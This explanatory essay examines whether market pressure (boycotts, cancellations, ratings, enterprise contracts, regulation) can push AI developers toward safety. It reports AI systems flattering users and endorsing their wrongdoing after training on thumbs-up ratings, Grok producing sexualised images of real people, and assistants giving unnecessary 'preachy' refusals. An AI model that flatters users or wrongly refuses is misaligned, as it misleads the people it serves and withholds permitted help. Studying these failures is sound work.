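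AI assistants fit part of this model well, since many customers would switch over a small difference in price or usage limits. But the model treats the harm each product causes as fixed, whereas a subscriber who switches for safety reasons hopes to change it. Kaufmann and colleagues expect dampening to work differently when firms have market power, especially if their profits pay for something harmful. They add that dampening might even reverse, so that one buyer's effect grows, when today's purchases affect a firm's later choices.

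### What consumers expect their choices to do

In October 2023, Kaufmann and colleagues asked 2,000 American consumers to estimate how a change in their own consumption would affect total world consumption. Each person considered one of eight changes, such as cutting their yearly fuel use from 400 gallons to 200 or replacing ordinary coffee with fair-trade coffee.

On average, 54 per cent of respondents expected the total to change by exactly as much as their own consumption did, while 38 per cent expected a smaller change. Another 7 per cent expected a larger one, usually because they thought others would follow their example. Most of the 38 per cent expected no effect at all, which is more pessimistic than the single-product model, in which one person's choice always has some effect. The sample had a higher share of graduates and Democrats than the population, but the results held after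 the researchers corrected for this.

These beliefs matter because many people act only if they expect results. Survey respondents also said what they would pay to reduce their own contribution to a harm, such as carbon emissions or low wages, both if this reduced the worldwide total and if it did not. Half would pay only if the total fell. Only 19 per cent valued both reductions equally. If AI users think the same way, many who are worried about safety will keep their subscriptions because they believe cancelling would change nothing.

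People who expected a small effect mentioned other consumers making up the difference in 38 per cent of their explanations. In the other 62 per cent, they argued that one person is too small to matter, which is a different argument from dampening.

### The chance of tipping a decision

A developer responds to large numbers of customers. It does not buy a new computer for every subscription or hold a safety meeting after every cancellation, so one customer more or less seems to make no difference.

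The philosopher Shelly Kagan answers this objection in *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011), using chicken as the example. A butcher orders chickens in crates of 25 and sends for another crate only when 25 more have been sold. Most purchases therefore change nothing. But a customer who does not know how many others will buy that day has a 1 in 25 chance of making the difference between one order and the next, and in that case 25 more chickens are raised and killed. The expected effect is

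1/25 × 25 chickens = 1 chicken

The size of the crate does not change the expected effect of one purchase, because a larger crate makes the customer less likely to trigger an order but makes the order larger by the same factor. Kagan allows an exception for a customer who knows how many other people will buy. If 66 others will certainly buy a chicken that day, the 67th purchase cannot trigger an order for another crate, so it does no harm.

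Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, argues that this exception is closer to the normal case. His example is a man who prints 20,000 paper T-shirts every month and always sells between 14,000 and 16,000. If he sold more than 18,000, he would print 25,000 the next month. A customer who knows this has almost no chance of buying the shirt that takes sales past 18,000, far below the 1 in 5,000 chance that would make the expected effect one extra shirt.

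Budolfson thinks real supply chains contain similar slack. Shops throw away some meat or sell it for dog food, wholesalers keep spare stock, and ranchers decide how many cattle to raise mainly by what their land and money allow. Each of these can absorb a small change in sales before it reaches the farm. The slack can be small as long as it is reliably there.

Isaacs, Lerner and Russell (2022), in *Counting Your Chickens*, accept that Kagan's arithmetic can fail but deny that it usually fails by much. They cite an estimate that a million extra chicken purchases spread across the United States lead to about 760,000 extra chickens, an average of 0.76 per purchase. (Dampening accounts for the other 240,000, since the extra demand raises the price and other people buy less.) If one purchase has almost no expected effect, others must have more than the average, and an ordinary shopper has no reason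 to think that theirs has less. A shop employee who knows exactly when the shop reorders might have such a reason.

They also calculated the effect for a restaurant chain that another philosopher had invented as a case of extreme slack, which had not changed its monthly order in ten years. Buying a chicken's worth of sandwiches there would still lead to more than 0.08 extra chickens on average. Norcross, who had earlier made the same kind of argument as Kagan, also replied that the objections to it fail.

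Isaacs and colleagues have the better case for ordinary goods, because production clearly follows large changes in demand. The same is probably true of AI use over several years. The effect on safety decisions is harder to estimate, because nobody has a figure like 0.76 for how much safer a developer becomes when a million customers leave. Without one, the threshold argument shows only that each cancellation has some share in the result if mass cancellations work, not that a single cancellation has any effect.

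The size of that share depends on what people know about the protest. Suppose a developer would restore a safeguard if 500,000 people cancelled over its removal. If about 20,000 are expected to cancel, the next person has almost no chance of tipping the decision, as with the T-shirts. But if the number is equally likely to be anything from 400,000 to 600,000, one more cancellation has a 1 in 200,000 chance of being decisive. If the safeguard would prevent 10 million dollars' worth of harm, that chance is worth 50 dollars, considerably more than the trouble of switching between two 20-dollar plans.

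### Boycotts compared with shareholder votes

In *Exit versus Voice*, Broccardo, Hart and Zingales (2022) examine whether refusing to deal with a company that harms outsiders works better than voting to change it. In their model, many small firms make the same product. Each firm causes harm *h* unless it pays a fixed cost *d* to become clean. Some people are socially responsible, meaning they give other people's welfare some weight in their decisions, but less than their own. Everyone knows the harm and the cost, and consumers can tell which firms are clean.

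Voice in this model means a binding shareholder vote. The model does not include customer complaints, so its results do not show whether complaining to OpenAI works better than cancelling.

Voting works well because each shareholder pays so little. In 1984, the chemical company DuPont could have spent 19 million dollars to burn a toxic waste product. It released the waste into the Ohio River instead, causing harm that researchers later put at 350 million dollars. If DuPont had paid to burn it, an investor with 500,000 dollars spread across the whole American stock market would have lost about 19 cents. Anyone who cares even slightly about other people would vote to spend the money. If most shareholders are like this, the firm stops polluting exactly when the harm exceeds the cost of preventing it. An owner with a fifth of the company would lose 3.8 million dollars and might well vote against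 it.

A boycott is less effective, even if the people who join it never waver. When a share *v* of consumers refuse to buy from dirty firms, the number of firms that become clean is

*vN* − *dv*(1 − *v*) ÷ *t*

where *N* is the number of firms and *t* measures how far the price must fall for a consumer to buy one more unit. The first term is the boycotters' share of all firms, and the second is what they lose through price changes. Clean firms have to charge *d* more than dirty ones to earn the same profit, so the boycotters buy less than they did before. The price of the dirty product falls, and people who do not care about the harm buy more of it.

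Suppose *d* ÷ (*tN*) is 0.5. A boycott by 10 per cent of consumers then makes 5.5 per cent of firms clean, and a boycott by half of consumers makes 37.5 per cent clean. All firms become clean only if every consumer joins.

A boycott may attract few people, because each boycotter pays the higher price alone. Broccardo and colleagues show that nobody takes part if the weight they give to other people's welfare, multiplied by the harm *h*, is less than three-quarters of *d*, the cost of preventing it. With DuPont's figures, a consumer would have to be willing to give up about 4 cents to spare others a dollar of harm. The amount is this low because the harm is more than 18 times the cost of preventing it. If the harm were only twice the cost, the consumer would have to give up at least 37 cents.

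Boycotters also struggle to make credible promises. Once a firm has paid to become clean, boycotters can save money by going back to a dirty firm, and a firm that expects this has little reason to pay. An AI developer has the same reason for doubt when a customer who pays by the month promises to stay if it delays a risky model. A promise from a large organisation is easier to check. Broccardo and colleagues mention Unilever, which announced in June 2020 that it would stop advertising on Facebook and Twitter for the rest of the year, and anyone could check whether it did.

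Boycotts (exit) sometimes work better than shareholder votes (voice). If most shareholders care only about money, a vote changes nothing, but a committed minority of consumers may still change what some firms do. A boycott can also change what people want, which the model leaves out. Journalists may report on a shareholder vote twice, when it is announced and when the votes are counted, but they can report on a boycott each time somebody well known joins. This publicity puts pressure on people who would not otherwise have cared. It can help a bad cause as easily as a good one. Even in the model, a boycott sometimes makes firms spend more on preventing a harm than the harm would have cost.

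Outsiders cannot win a shareholder vote at many companies. *Exit vs. Voice* names Facebook, where Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the votes, and Koch Industries, which is privately held. OpenAI is also private, so ordinary subscribers cannot buy its shares on the stock market and vote on its safety policy. Anthropic has filed to sell shares to the public, but whether small investors could influence it would depend on how many votes their shares carried. For now, most people who want to pressure either company have to do it as customers.

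The model also assumes many small competing firms, whereas a handful of companies dominate the market for AI assistants. This concentration may help boycotters. Broccardo and colleagues discuss a town where a single employer hires all the workers. If enough workers refuse to work for a polluter, the employer does better by paying for the clean-up so that it can hire any of them, and the workers who refused lose nothing. A large AI developer faces a similar choice when a safety measure would cost less than losing the customers who would otherwise leave.

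## When a safer product pays the developer

A developer that knows some customers will leave over safety still has to decide whether keeping them is worth the expense. A safeguard raises its profit if

margin on customers kept or gained + liability avoided > cost of the safeguard + margin on customers driven away

The margin is what a customer pays minus the cost of serving them. Liability is the damages and fines the company would otherwise have to pay.

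### How many customers a safeguard needs

Suppose a safeguard costs 100 million dollars a year in staff and computing, and the developer earns a margin of 120 dollars a year on each subscriber, half the yearly price of a 20-dollar plan. Leaving liability aside, the safeguard pays for itself if it brings in or keeps

100,000,000 ÷ 120 ≈ 833,000 subscribers

This is a net figure. If 200,000 subscribers leave because the safeguard also blocks some honest requests, it has to attract or keep about 1,033,000 others. If the safeguard saves the company 40 million dollars in damages and fines, the net figure falls to 500,000.

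New subscribers bring in less, because many soon cancel. At OpenAI's retention rates, a new subscriber pays about 150 dollars in the first year, yielding 75 dollars in profit at the same rate of profit. The developer would then need 1.33 million new subscribers to cover the cost within a year. It could also cover the cost with 2,000 organisations that each spend 100,000 dollars. Anthropic reported about six times as many customers of that size in September.

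Testing a model costs about the same however many people use it, so large companies can bear the cost more easily. 833,000 subscribers are about 4 per cent of the total for a developer with 20 million, and more than 40 per cent for one with 2 million.

Delaying a release also costs money, through lost sales. A company with Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of 17 billion dollars takes in about 11 billion every two months. If a two-month delay cost it 3 per cent of those sales, it would lose about 340 million dollars. At a 50 per cent margin, that is 170 million dollars of profit, as much as 1.4 million subscribers bring in over a year.

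### Who is harmed, and who would pay to prevent it

If each subscription led to an average of $30 of harm a year, a safeguard that prevented all of it for $10 per subscription would be worth having. But whether a developer can profit from it depends on who suffers the harm.

If the subscribers themselves suffer the harm and know about it, they should be willing to pay up to 30 dollars more for the safer assistant. The developer can then raise its price by 10 dollars or more, or keep the price and win customers from a rival.

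If the victims are strangers, such as people who receive fraudulent letters, a subscriber who cares one-twentieth as much about a stranger's loss as about their own would pay only 1.50 dollars towards a safeguard that costs 10. The developer also loses the subscriptions of the fraudsters and of any honest users whose requests it wrongly refuses. *Environmental Quality and Monopoly Pricing* (Amir, Gama and Maret, 2019) mentions a similar pattern in organic food, where survey evidence suggests that buyers often pay more for the expected benefit to their own health than for the benefit to the environment.

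A developer liable to strangers for the full 30 dollars would install the safeguard even if no customer cared. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, finds it uncertain whether existing law can make developers pay for such harm. Victims can sue, but they may struggle to trace the harm to a particular design choice, and responsibility is spread among the model's developer, the companies that build on it and the people who use it. One externality the report describes is the harm to people when others make sexual images of them without their consent.

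Developers have even less incentive to prevent catastrophic harm. Suppose a safeguard that costs 100 million dollars reduces the chance of a disaster by 1 in 10,000, and the disaster would cost each of 8 billion people 1,000 dollars. The expected benefit is 10 cents per person, or 800 million dollars in total. A developer's 10 million subscribers receive only 1 million dollars of that, and they would receive it even if they didn't subscribe. Liability adds little incentive, because a company cannot pay more in damages than it owns.

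A developer would still have some reason to act. Its managers and staff would also suffer in the disaster, and even a small accident might frighten customers away from the whole industry. According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 after tests could not rule out that the models might help novices develop biological weapons. Few subscribers are likely to have chosen an assistant for those safeguards, so the companies probably acted because they were concerned about the danger themselves, or because they feared regulators or damage to their reputations.

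### The marginal customer and the average one

A developer may neglect even a safeguard that benefits its own customers. Spence (1975), in *Monopoly, Quality, and Regulation*, traced this problem to information missing from prices. A company that charges everyone the same price can raise it only as far as the marginal customer, the one closest to leaving, will accept. Its sales therefore don't show how much the other customers would pay for better quality.

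Suppose three people value an assistant at 30, 25 and 20 dollars a month. The developer earns most by charging 20 dollars and selling to all three, which brings in 60 dollars if we ignore other costs. The three would pay a further 9, 6 and 1 dollars respectively for a safeguard that costs 3 dollars per customer, so together they value it at 16 dollars and it costs 9 to provide to all of them. But if the developer adds it, it can charge at most 21 dollars without losing a customer, which leaves 54 dollars after the cost of the safeguard. Charging 31 dollars and selling to two leaves 56, which is still less than the 60 it earns without the safeguard.

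If the order is reversed, so that the customer closest to leaving values the safeguard at 9 dollars and the keenest values it at 1, the developer can charge all three 29 dollars and keep 78 after the cost. It would add the safeguard even at a cost of 6 dollars per customer, or 18 in total, which is more than the 16 dollars the safeguard is worth to them.

A monopolist may supply too little quality if the marginal customer values it less than the average customer does, and too much if the marginal customer values it more. Amir and colleagues apply Spence's approach to environmental quality and add that a monopolist that cannot change its price always supplies too little. It gains from better quality only when that attracts new buyers, and gains nothing from pleasing people who would have bought the product anyway. OpenAI has kept ChatGPT Plus at 20 dollars for years, though no regulator fixes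 the price, so this result may describe its position fairly well. These comparisons leave out harm to outsiders, which would be a further reason to expect too little quality.

But OpenAI is not a monopolist, and the card-payment study suggests that competition gives it many marginal customers. The subscribers who switch most easily may be responding to prices and new models, though, and those who care most about safety may already have settled on a developer they trust. Nobody has measured how much these two groups overlap.

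A loyal customer can complain, but the developer has little financial reason to act on the complaint if it expects the customer to stay.

### When other companies build on the model

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) analyses spending on safety when one AI provider sells access to its model to several competing firms. In its example, the firms are travel agencies with chatbots, and an agency's reputation suffers if its chatbot gives a customer wrong legal advice about cancelling a booking.

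The provider first decides how much to spend on making its model safer. Each firm then bargains with the provider over the fee for using the model. Next, each firm decides how much safety training to add, for example with its own records of customer conversations. Finally, the firms decide how much to produce and compete for customers. Everyone maximises profit at each step.

The firms bear the whole cost of accidents, through lost reputation or penalties. A firm's cost for each unit it sells is

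*a* + *b* ÷ (*k* + *n*^*ρ*)^*β*

where *k* is the amount of safety data the firm collects and *n* is the amount the provider has used. The number *ρ*, between 0 and 1, measures how well the provider's general data suit the firm's particular task. If *ρ* is 0.5, then 10,000 of the provider's examples are worth 100 of the firm's own. The second term is the cost of accidents, which falls as the training data grow, and *β* sets how quickly it falls. The first term, *a*, is the cost that would remain with perfect training.

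Each firm has a target for the total and collects only what the provider has not supplied. If the target is 100 and the provider's data are worth 40, the firm adds 60. If the provider raises its contribution to 70, the firm cuts its own to 30, and its chatbot is no safer.

Competition tends to make each firm aim for more safety data than would maximise the industry's profit. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can sell more and take business from its rivals. That business is a gain for the firm but only a transfer within the industry. In Tsoy's equations, when five firms sell moderately close substitutes (0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1), a firm gains about 2.3 times as much from cutting its own costs as the industry does. If *β* is 1, each firm then aims for about one and a half times as much safety data as would maximise industry profit. This is still about 3 per cent less than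 the best amount when consumers' gains from lower prices and higher output are also counted.

More competition does not always mean more safety. Each additional firm reduces the others' profits, so they have less to gain from investing, and total investment can fall.

The provider has a weaker incentive because it pays for improvements that benefit every firm and recovers only part of their value. Suppose an improvement costs 6 million dollars and is worth 1 million to each of ten firms. All ten would be better off if each paid 600,000 dollars for it. But the firms bargain with the provider separately, after it has spent the money. If the provider gets half of each firm's gain, it would receive 5 million dollars and lose 1 million, so it doesn't make the improvement. Tsoy finds that the provider invests more when firms pay a flat fee on top of the computing cost than when it takes its profit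 on each token.

A law that moves part of the existing liability from the firms to the provider would not change this, because the provider would charge higher fees. A minimum safety standard would increase investment, but a very strict one could drive the provider out of the market or lead firms not to use AI.

If enough travellers abandon an agency after its chatbot misinforms them, the agency will pay more for a safer model. But Tsoy assumes that safety training never makes the product less useful, so the calculation leaves out customers who leave because of a safeguard. The analysis also covers only frequent, limited errors and excludes catastrophic risks. This exclusion matters because the firms that buy models pay for safety to protect their own reputations, and few people would blame a travel agency if somebody used the same model to make a virus.

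### Competition to release first

Developers also compete to release better models first, and Bengio and colleagues warn that a company that delays a model for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious rival. Governments face a similar choice between caution and speed when they regard AI as a strategic asset and doubt that other countries will be as careful. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated frameworks for managing severe risks, but most such measures are voluntary, and there is little evidence on how well they work.

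Anthropic changed its framework partly because of its rivals. The company had promised to stop training a model that reached certain levels of capability unless it could be sure the model was safe, as Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* explains. The February 2026 revision removed that promise. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund of the Centre for the Governance of AI call the revision the most significant update to the policy so far.

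Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that it made little sense to bind the company alone "if competitors are blazing ahead". According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, Anthropic argues in its new policy that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Firstpost quotes Anthropic as giving another reason, that governments had come to put competitiveness and growth ahead of safety.

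Zvi Mowshowitz criticised the change in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writing that Anthropic was giving up firm barriers to release and would rely on arguments that it found reasonable. He still preferred that the company withdraw a commitment openly rather than break it silently. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect from July, still has an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

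Anthropic's argument is plausible, but any company that wanted to drop an expensive promise could make the same argument. Customers who subscribed to Claude in 2025 because of the promise to pause also took a risk, since they were paying partly for future conduct and the company was free to change its mind.

Developers can show restraint despite competition. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that by late November 2026, Anthropic had pushed back the release schedule for its most advanced models and delayed the initial training of its next one by six weeks. By then, many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic had come to believe that their companies' most powerful internal models were no longer safe to release.

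### Whether safety wins contracts

A company known for safety might recover some of these costs from organisations, which supply most of Anthropic's revenue. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, describes a "Race to the Top" in which rivals have to copy good practices to keep up. Its main example is recruitment. When someone joins Anthropic because of a particular practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He reports that after a few candidates do so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He adds that customers sometimes have a similar effect.

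The recruits' method works because they give their reason and because good AI researchers are scarce. A large customer could do the same by telling an unsuccessful bidder that it lost the contract because of its safety record. Amodei has an obvious interest in this account, since it lets Anthropic use its commercial success to argue that it is good for safety.

There is little independent evidence that safety wins enterprise contracts. Developers offer enterprise buyers custom legal terms and data protections, which indirectly suggest what these buyers want. These offerings mostly concern risks to the buyer. A bank, for example, has good reason to insist that an assistant not leak its clients' records or give them bad advice, because the bank would be held responsible.

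A bank gains much less from asking whether the developer would delay a dangerous model. It could still ask during contract negotiations, but a purchasing manager who accepts a slower or more expensive model for the public's sake may struggle to justify the decision to the bank's owners.

### Developers' calls for binding rules

In autumn 2026, the heads of the leading developers asked for limits on themselves and their competitors. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that Amodei called for slower development on 12 September, and that within nine hours the four biggest laboratories had endorsed putting safety before growth. They signed a voluntary accord at the White House later that month.

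On 30 November they went further. Amodei proposed a law requiring risk assessments, independent audits and evaluators working inside the laboratories. Developers would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one, and the government could block training or releases. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, co-founders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for shared safety standards and limits on how capable AI should become relative to people. They also defended commercial competition, saying it drives progress and gives people choice. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed a call for a global agreement on human control of AI, and Microsoft's head of AI, Mustafa Suleyman, said there was no way forward without regulation. VandeHei and Allen note that none of this had produced a new law by early December.

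A company may want such a rule but be unwilling to follow it alone. Suppose two developers are each considering a two-month delay. A developer that delays alone loses 300 million dollars of profit, mostly because customers go to the other. If both delay, each loses only 20 million, because neither gains an advantage over the other. Managers who would give up to 100 million dollars for a safer release will agree to delay together but will not delay alone. A rule that binds both developers removes most of the last term in the profit condition, because annoyed customers can't switch to a less careful rival.

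Customers cannot easily do the same. They can reward one developer for being more careful than another, but if all developers slow down together, customers have nobody to switch to or from. The executives' requests are therefore some evidence that they do not expect customers to pay for restraint on the most dangerous models.

Critics see self-interest in Amodei's plan. David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of advisers on science and technology, called it "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. Sacks argues that large laboratories can afford the fixed costs of compliance, while the makers of small custom models cannot. A requirement that cost 100 million dollars a year would take 0.2 per cent of OpenAI's annualised revenue of 50 billion, but 20 per cent of the revenue of a company with revenue of 500 million. Safety advocates point out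 that small models can also be dangerous, especially those that anyone can download and alter.

Other critics want regulation but do not want the companies to design it. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, but questions whether the industry should police itself. Karpf notes that Anthropic was winning and preparing to sell shares when its chief executive proposed slowing the race. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, Noah (2026) also supports regulation but warns against leaving it to Anthropic and OpenAI. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that by December, Amodei's proposals had met with a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic.

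Sacks's objection fits some of the proposals better than others. Audits and risk assessments burden small companies more than large ones, unless the law exempts small companies. The waiting period would mostly slow the leading companies and give their rivals time to catch up. A leader that cared only about market share would have little reason to ask for it, although it might if it expected Congress to pass something worse.

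## When users' ratings and habits pull against safety

People can influence an AI model without spending or withholding money. When someone clicks the thumbs-up under an answer, picks the better of two answers or comes back the next day, the developer can use that record to train its next model or to choose which version to release. Even a free user whose departure would save the company money has this influence. But most people rate an answer by whether they liked it, and an answer they liked may not be safe.

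### From one rating to a new model

Suppose a user tells ChatGPT that they plan to quit their job and sell homemade candles for a living. ChatGPT calls the plan brilliant, and the user clicks the thumbs-up. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how such clicks can change the model.

After a model has learned from a large amount of data, OpenAI trains it on ideal responses written by people or other models. The company then uses reinforcement learning, in which it gives the model a prompt, scores the responses, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. The score combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. Thumbs ratings can supply one of these signals. The candle-maker's click, combined with many others, then raises the score of encouraging answers to people with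 quite different plans.

How much this matters depends on the weight *w* that the developer gives to users' ratings. In a simplified case with only two signals,

score = (1 − *w*) × quality signal + *w* × rating signal

Suppose a candid answer about a candle business scores 0.8 for quality and 0.4 for ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.5 and 0.9. If ratings have a weight *w* of 0.1 and quality has the rest, the candid answer wins by 0.76 to 0.54. If *w* is 0.5, the flattering answer wins by 0.70 to 0.60. The flattering answer wins whenever *w* is above 0.375, so a developer could end up with a flattering model without having decided to make one.

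OpenAI considers users' reactions again when a new version is nearly ready. In an A/B test, it gives the new version to a small number of users and looks at their thumbs ratings, choices between pairs of answers and patterns of use. People who never rate anything still affect the result by how often they return.

A rating is more informative than a cancellation because it applies to a particular answer, but only the people in the conversation can give one. If an assistant refuses a fraudster's request for a fake bank letter, the fraudster can rate the refusal poorly, while the customer who would have lost money never sees the exchange. Ratings also do not reflect precautions that users cannot see, such as testing whether a model will help with biological weapons.

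### The flattering update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The new version flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Researchers call this excessive agreement sycophancy. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI traces the problem to several changes that had each looked beneficial, including better use of feedback, ChatGPT's memory and recent data. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

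Before release, the model did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and users in the A/B test seemed to like it. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, reports that these users were also more likely to come back each day. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. The company's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy, although Anthropic had developed one in 2022. OpenAI released the update based on the users' reactions and later described this as "the wrong call".

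The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI says that its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more worried about tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If they are right, OpenAI knew about the danger and still based its decision on the usage figures.

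Other users helped to reverse the update by complaining publicly as soon as it appeared. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had decided to withdraw it. That night it changed the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. This only partly solved the problem, because the restored version was one of "the last couple of" updates that Sam Altman had said were too sycophantic. OpenAI kept that version because it did not want to lose improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

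OpenAI also changed how it approves releases. It promised to add tests for sycophancy, to give its expert testers more say, and to block a model over problems with its personality or honesty even when A/B tests look good. These steps would reduce the influence of ratings on the final decision, though ratings can still shape the model during training.

### Why people reward an assistant that agrees with them

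Controlled experiments suggest that the A/B test result was not due to chance. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how often 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini, endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. The models did so 49 per cent more often than people did. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, choosing only posts whose writer the forum had judged to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the writer in 51 per cent of cases.

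The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, 1,605 participants imagined themselves in a quarrel and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with an assistant that the researchers had set up to either agree with or challenge them.

People who discussed their own conflict with the agreeable assistant rated themselves 25 per cent more in the right than those who talked to the critical one, and were 10 per cent less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined conflicts, at 43 and 62 per cent for feeling in the right and 21 and 28 per cent for willingness to make amends. When participants wrote to the other person, 75 per cent of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault,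 compared with 50 per cent of those who had received agreement.

Participants nevertheless rated the agreeable assistant's answers 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality, trusted it more, and in the live experiment were 13 per cent more inclined to use it again. Quality ratings in that experiment differed by only about half a point on a seven-point scale. But a company that tested two such versions on thousands of users and released the one with the higher average rating would reliably choose the agreeable one.

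Users cannot easily correct for this, because they may not notice the flattery. Participants often described the agreeable assistant as "objective", "fair" or "honest". A neutral tone did not weaken the flattery's effect on their judgement, nor did telling them that the reply came from an AI. Some of the harm also falls on the other person in the quarrel, who never gets an apology and does not rate the assistant's answers.

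Cheng and colleagues conclude that market forces alone are unlikely to solve the problem. The experiments support this for instant ratings but provide less evidence about long-term loyalty, because each participant saw only one version and gave an opinion straight afterwards. Someone who follows the assistant's advice and loses a friend might feel differently a month later. The experiments also had no neutral assistant, because people tended to read neutral answers as agreement. Part of the preference may therefore be a dislike of criticism.

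### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. The new model validated users less and pushed back more against delusions. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that psychiatrists at Stanford University and the non-profit Common Sense Media later found it better at detecting mental health problems, although it could still miss harmful patterns in a long conversation.

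Many users wanted GPT-4o back. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes whose writer said the model had helped them through anxiety and depression. Some subscribers cancelled, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations*. On 8 August, Altman announced that Plus subscribers could keep using GPT-4o and that OpenAI would track how much they used it (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). TechRadar's *So many ChatGPT users have said they're missing the older GPT-4o model* notes that free users did not get it back.

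Complaints backed by cancellations had therefore led OpenAI to act within a day. The protesters had several motives. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o, from just 381 accounts. About 27 per cent expressed an emotional attachment to the model and 13 per cent described relying on it, often for work. Many objected mainly to having no choice. A person can reasonably want notice before losing a working tool without wanting a less safe product.

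But the dispute soon extended to a safety measure. In September 2025, OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT could move a sensitive or emotional conversation to another model, regardless of which one the user had selected. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026), a study of 61,846 #keep4o posts, reports that this became another grievance.

In October, the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that a memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5 per cent by the end of the year. Also in October, Altman said that the company had mitigated the serious mental health problems, so ChatGPT could become friendlier again. When OpenAI (2026) announced GPT-4o's retirement in January, it wrote that the protesters' feedback had "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which had warmer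 personalities and more settings for tone. It was also working to reduce the unnecessary refusals and "preachy" answers that users had complained about.

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 because, it said, only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day. That would be about 800,000 people if ChatGPT had 800 million users. The share among paying customers must have been higher, because free users could not choose it. A second protest (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) did not save the model. The campaign was still active in October, according to 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026) ("Eight months after its removal, the campaign to save GPT-4o is still going"). One supporter had proposed that OpenAI publish the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that others could run it. Programmers can still pay to use GPT-4o until 14 January 2027, according to Digital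 Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026).

The protesters won six more months with GPT-4o, as well as warmer successors. The extension was a step backwards in the handling of distressed users, because it kept a weaker model available to people who were strongly attached to it. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model built for emotional attunement can lead its users to oppose its removal. If that happened here, the protest was partly a result of the model's design. The warmer successors are harder to judge, because a friendly assistant can still challenge a delusion. OpenAI responded faster to the protest than to earlier signs of harm. Its leaders received the first worrying emails about users' conversations in March 2025, and the company released a less validating default model in August, whereas subscribers who missed GPT-4o waited one day.

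### Grok during and after its image scandal

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, xAI's chatbot, to undress women and children in real photographs. Grok created and publicly shared at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women, according to *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026).

Grok's app became more popular as the news spread. *Grok Is Gaining on ChatGPT and Gemini* (Kantrowitz, 2026), citing the analytics firm Apptopia, reports that daily downloads rose from around 500,000 in late December to nearly a million in early January. Grok's share of daily American chatbot app users rose from 12.0 per cent in December to 15.2 per cent in January. Reuters' *Musk's AI chatbot Grok gains US market share amid sexualized images backlash* (2026) also uses Apptopia's data but gives shares of 14 and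 17.8 per cent, possibly because the two counts cover different apps. In January, Grok also entered the ten most downloaded apps in Apple's App Store for the first time, according to Appfigures' *Another Billion Dollar Month*.

The scandal may not have caused the rise. Grok had been growing quickly for a year, from a share of under 2 per cent in January 2025, and it had other attractions, including an animated companion that would take part in sexual fantasies. Users also made many of the images through Grok's account on X, which did not require the separate app. Still, if disgusted customers were leaving, newcomers more than replaced them. Apptopia found that American downloads were 29 per cent higher in the first quarter of 2026 than in the previous quarter, and that a smaller share of users stopped using the app.

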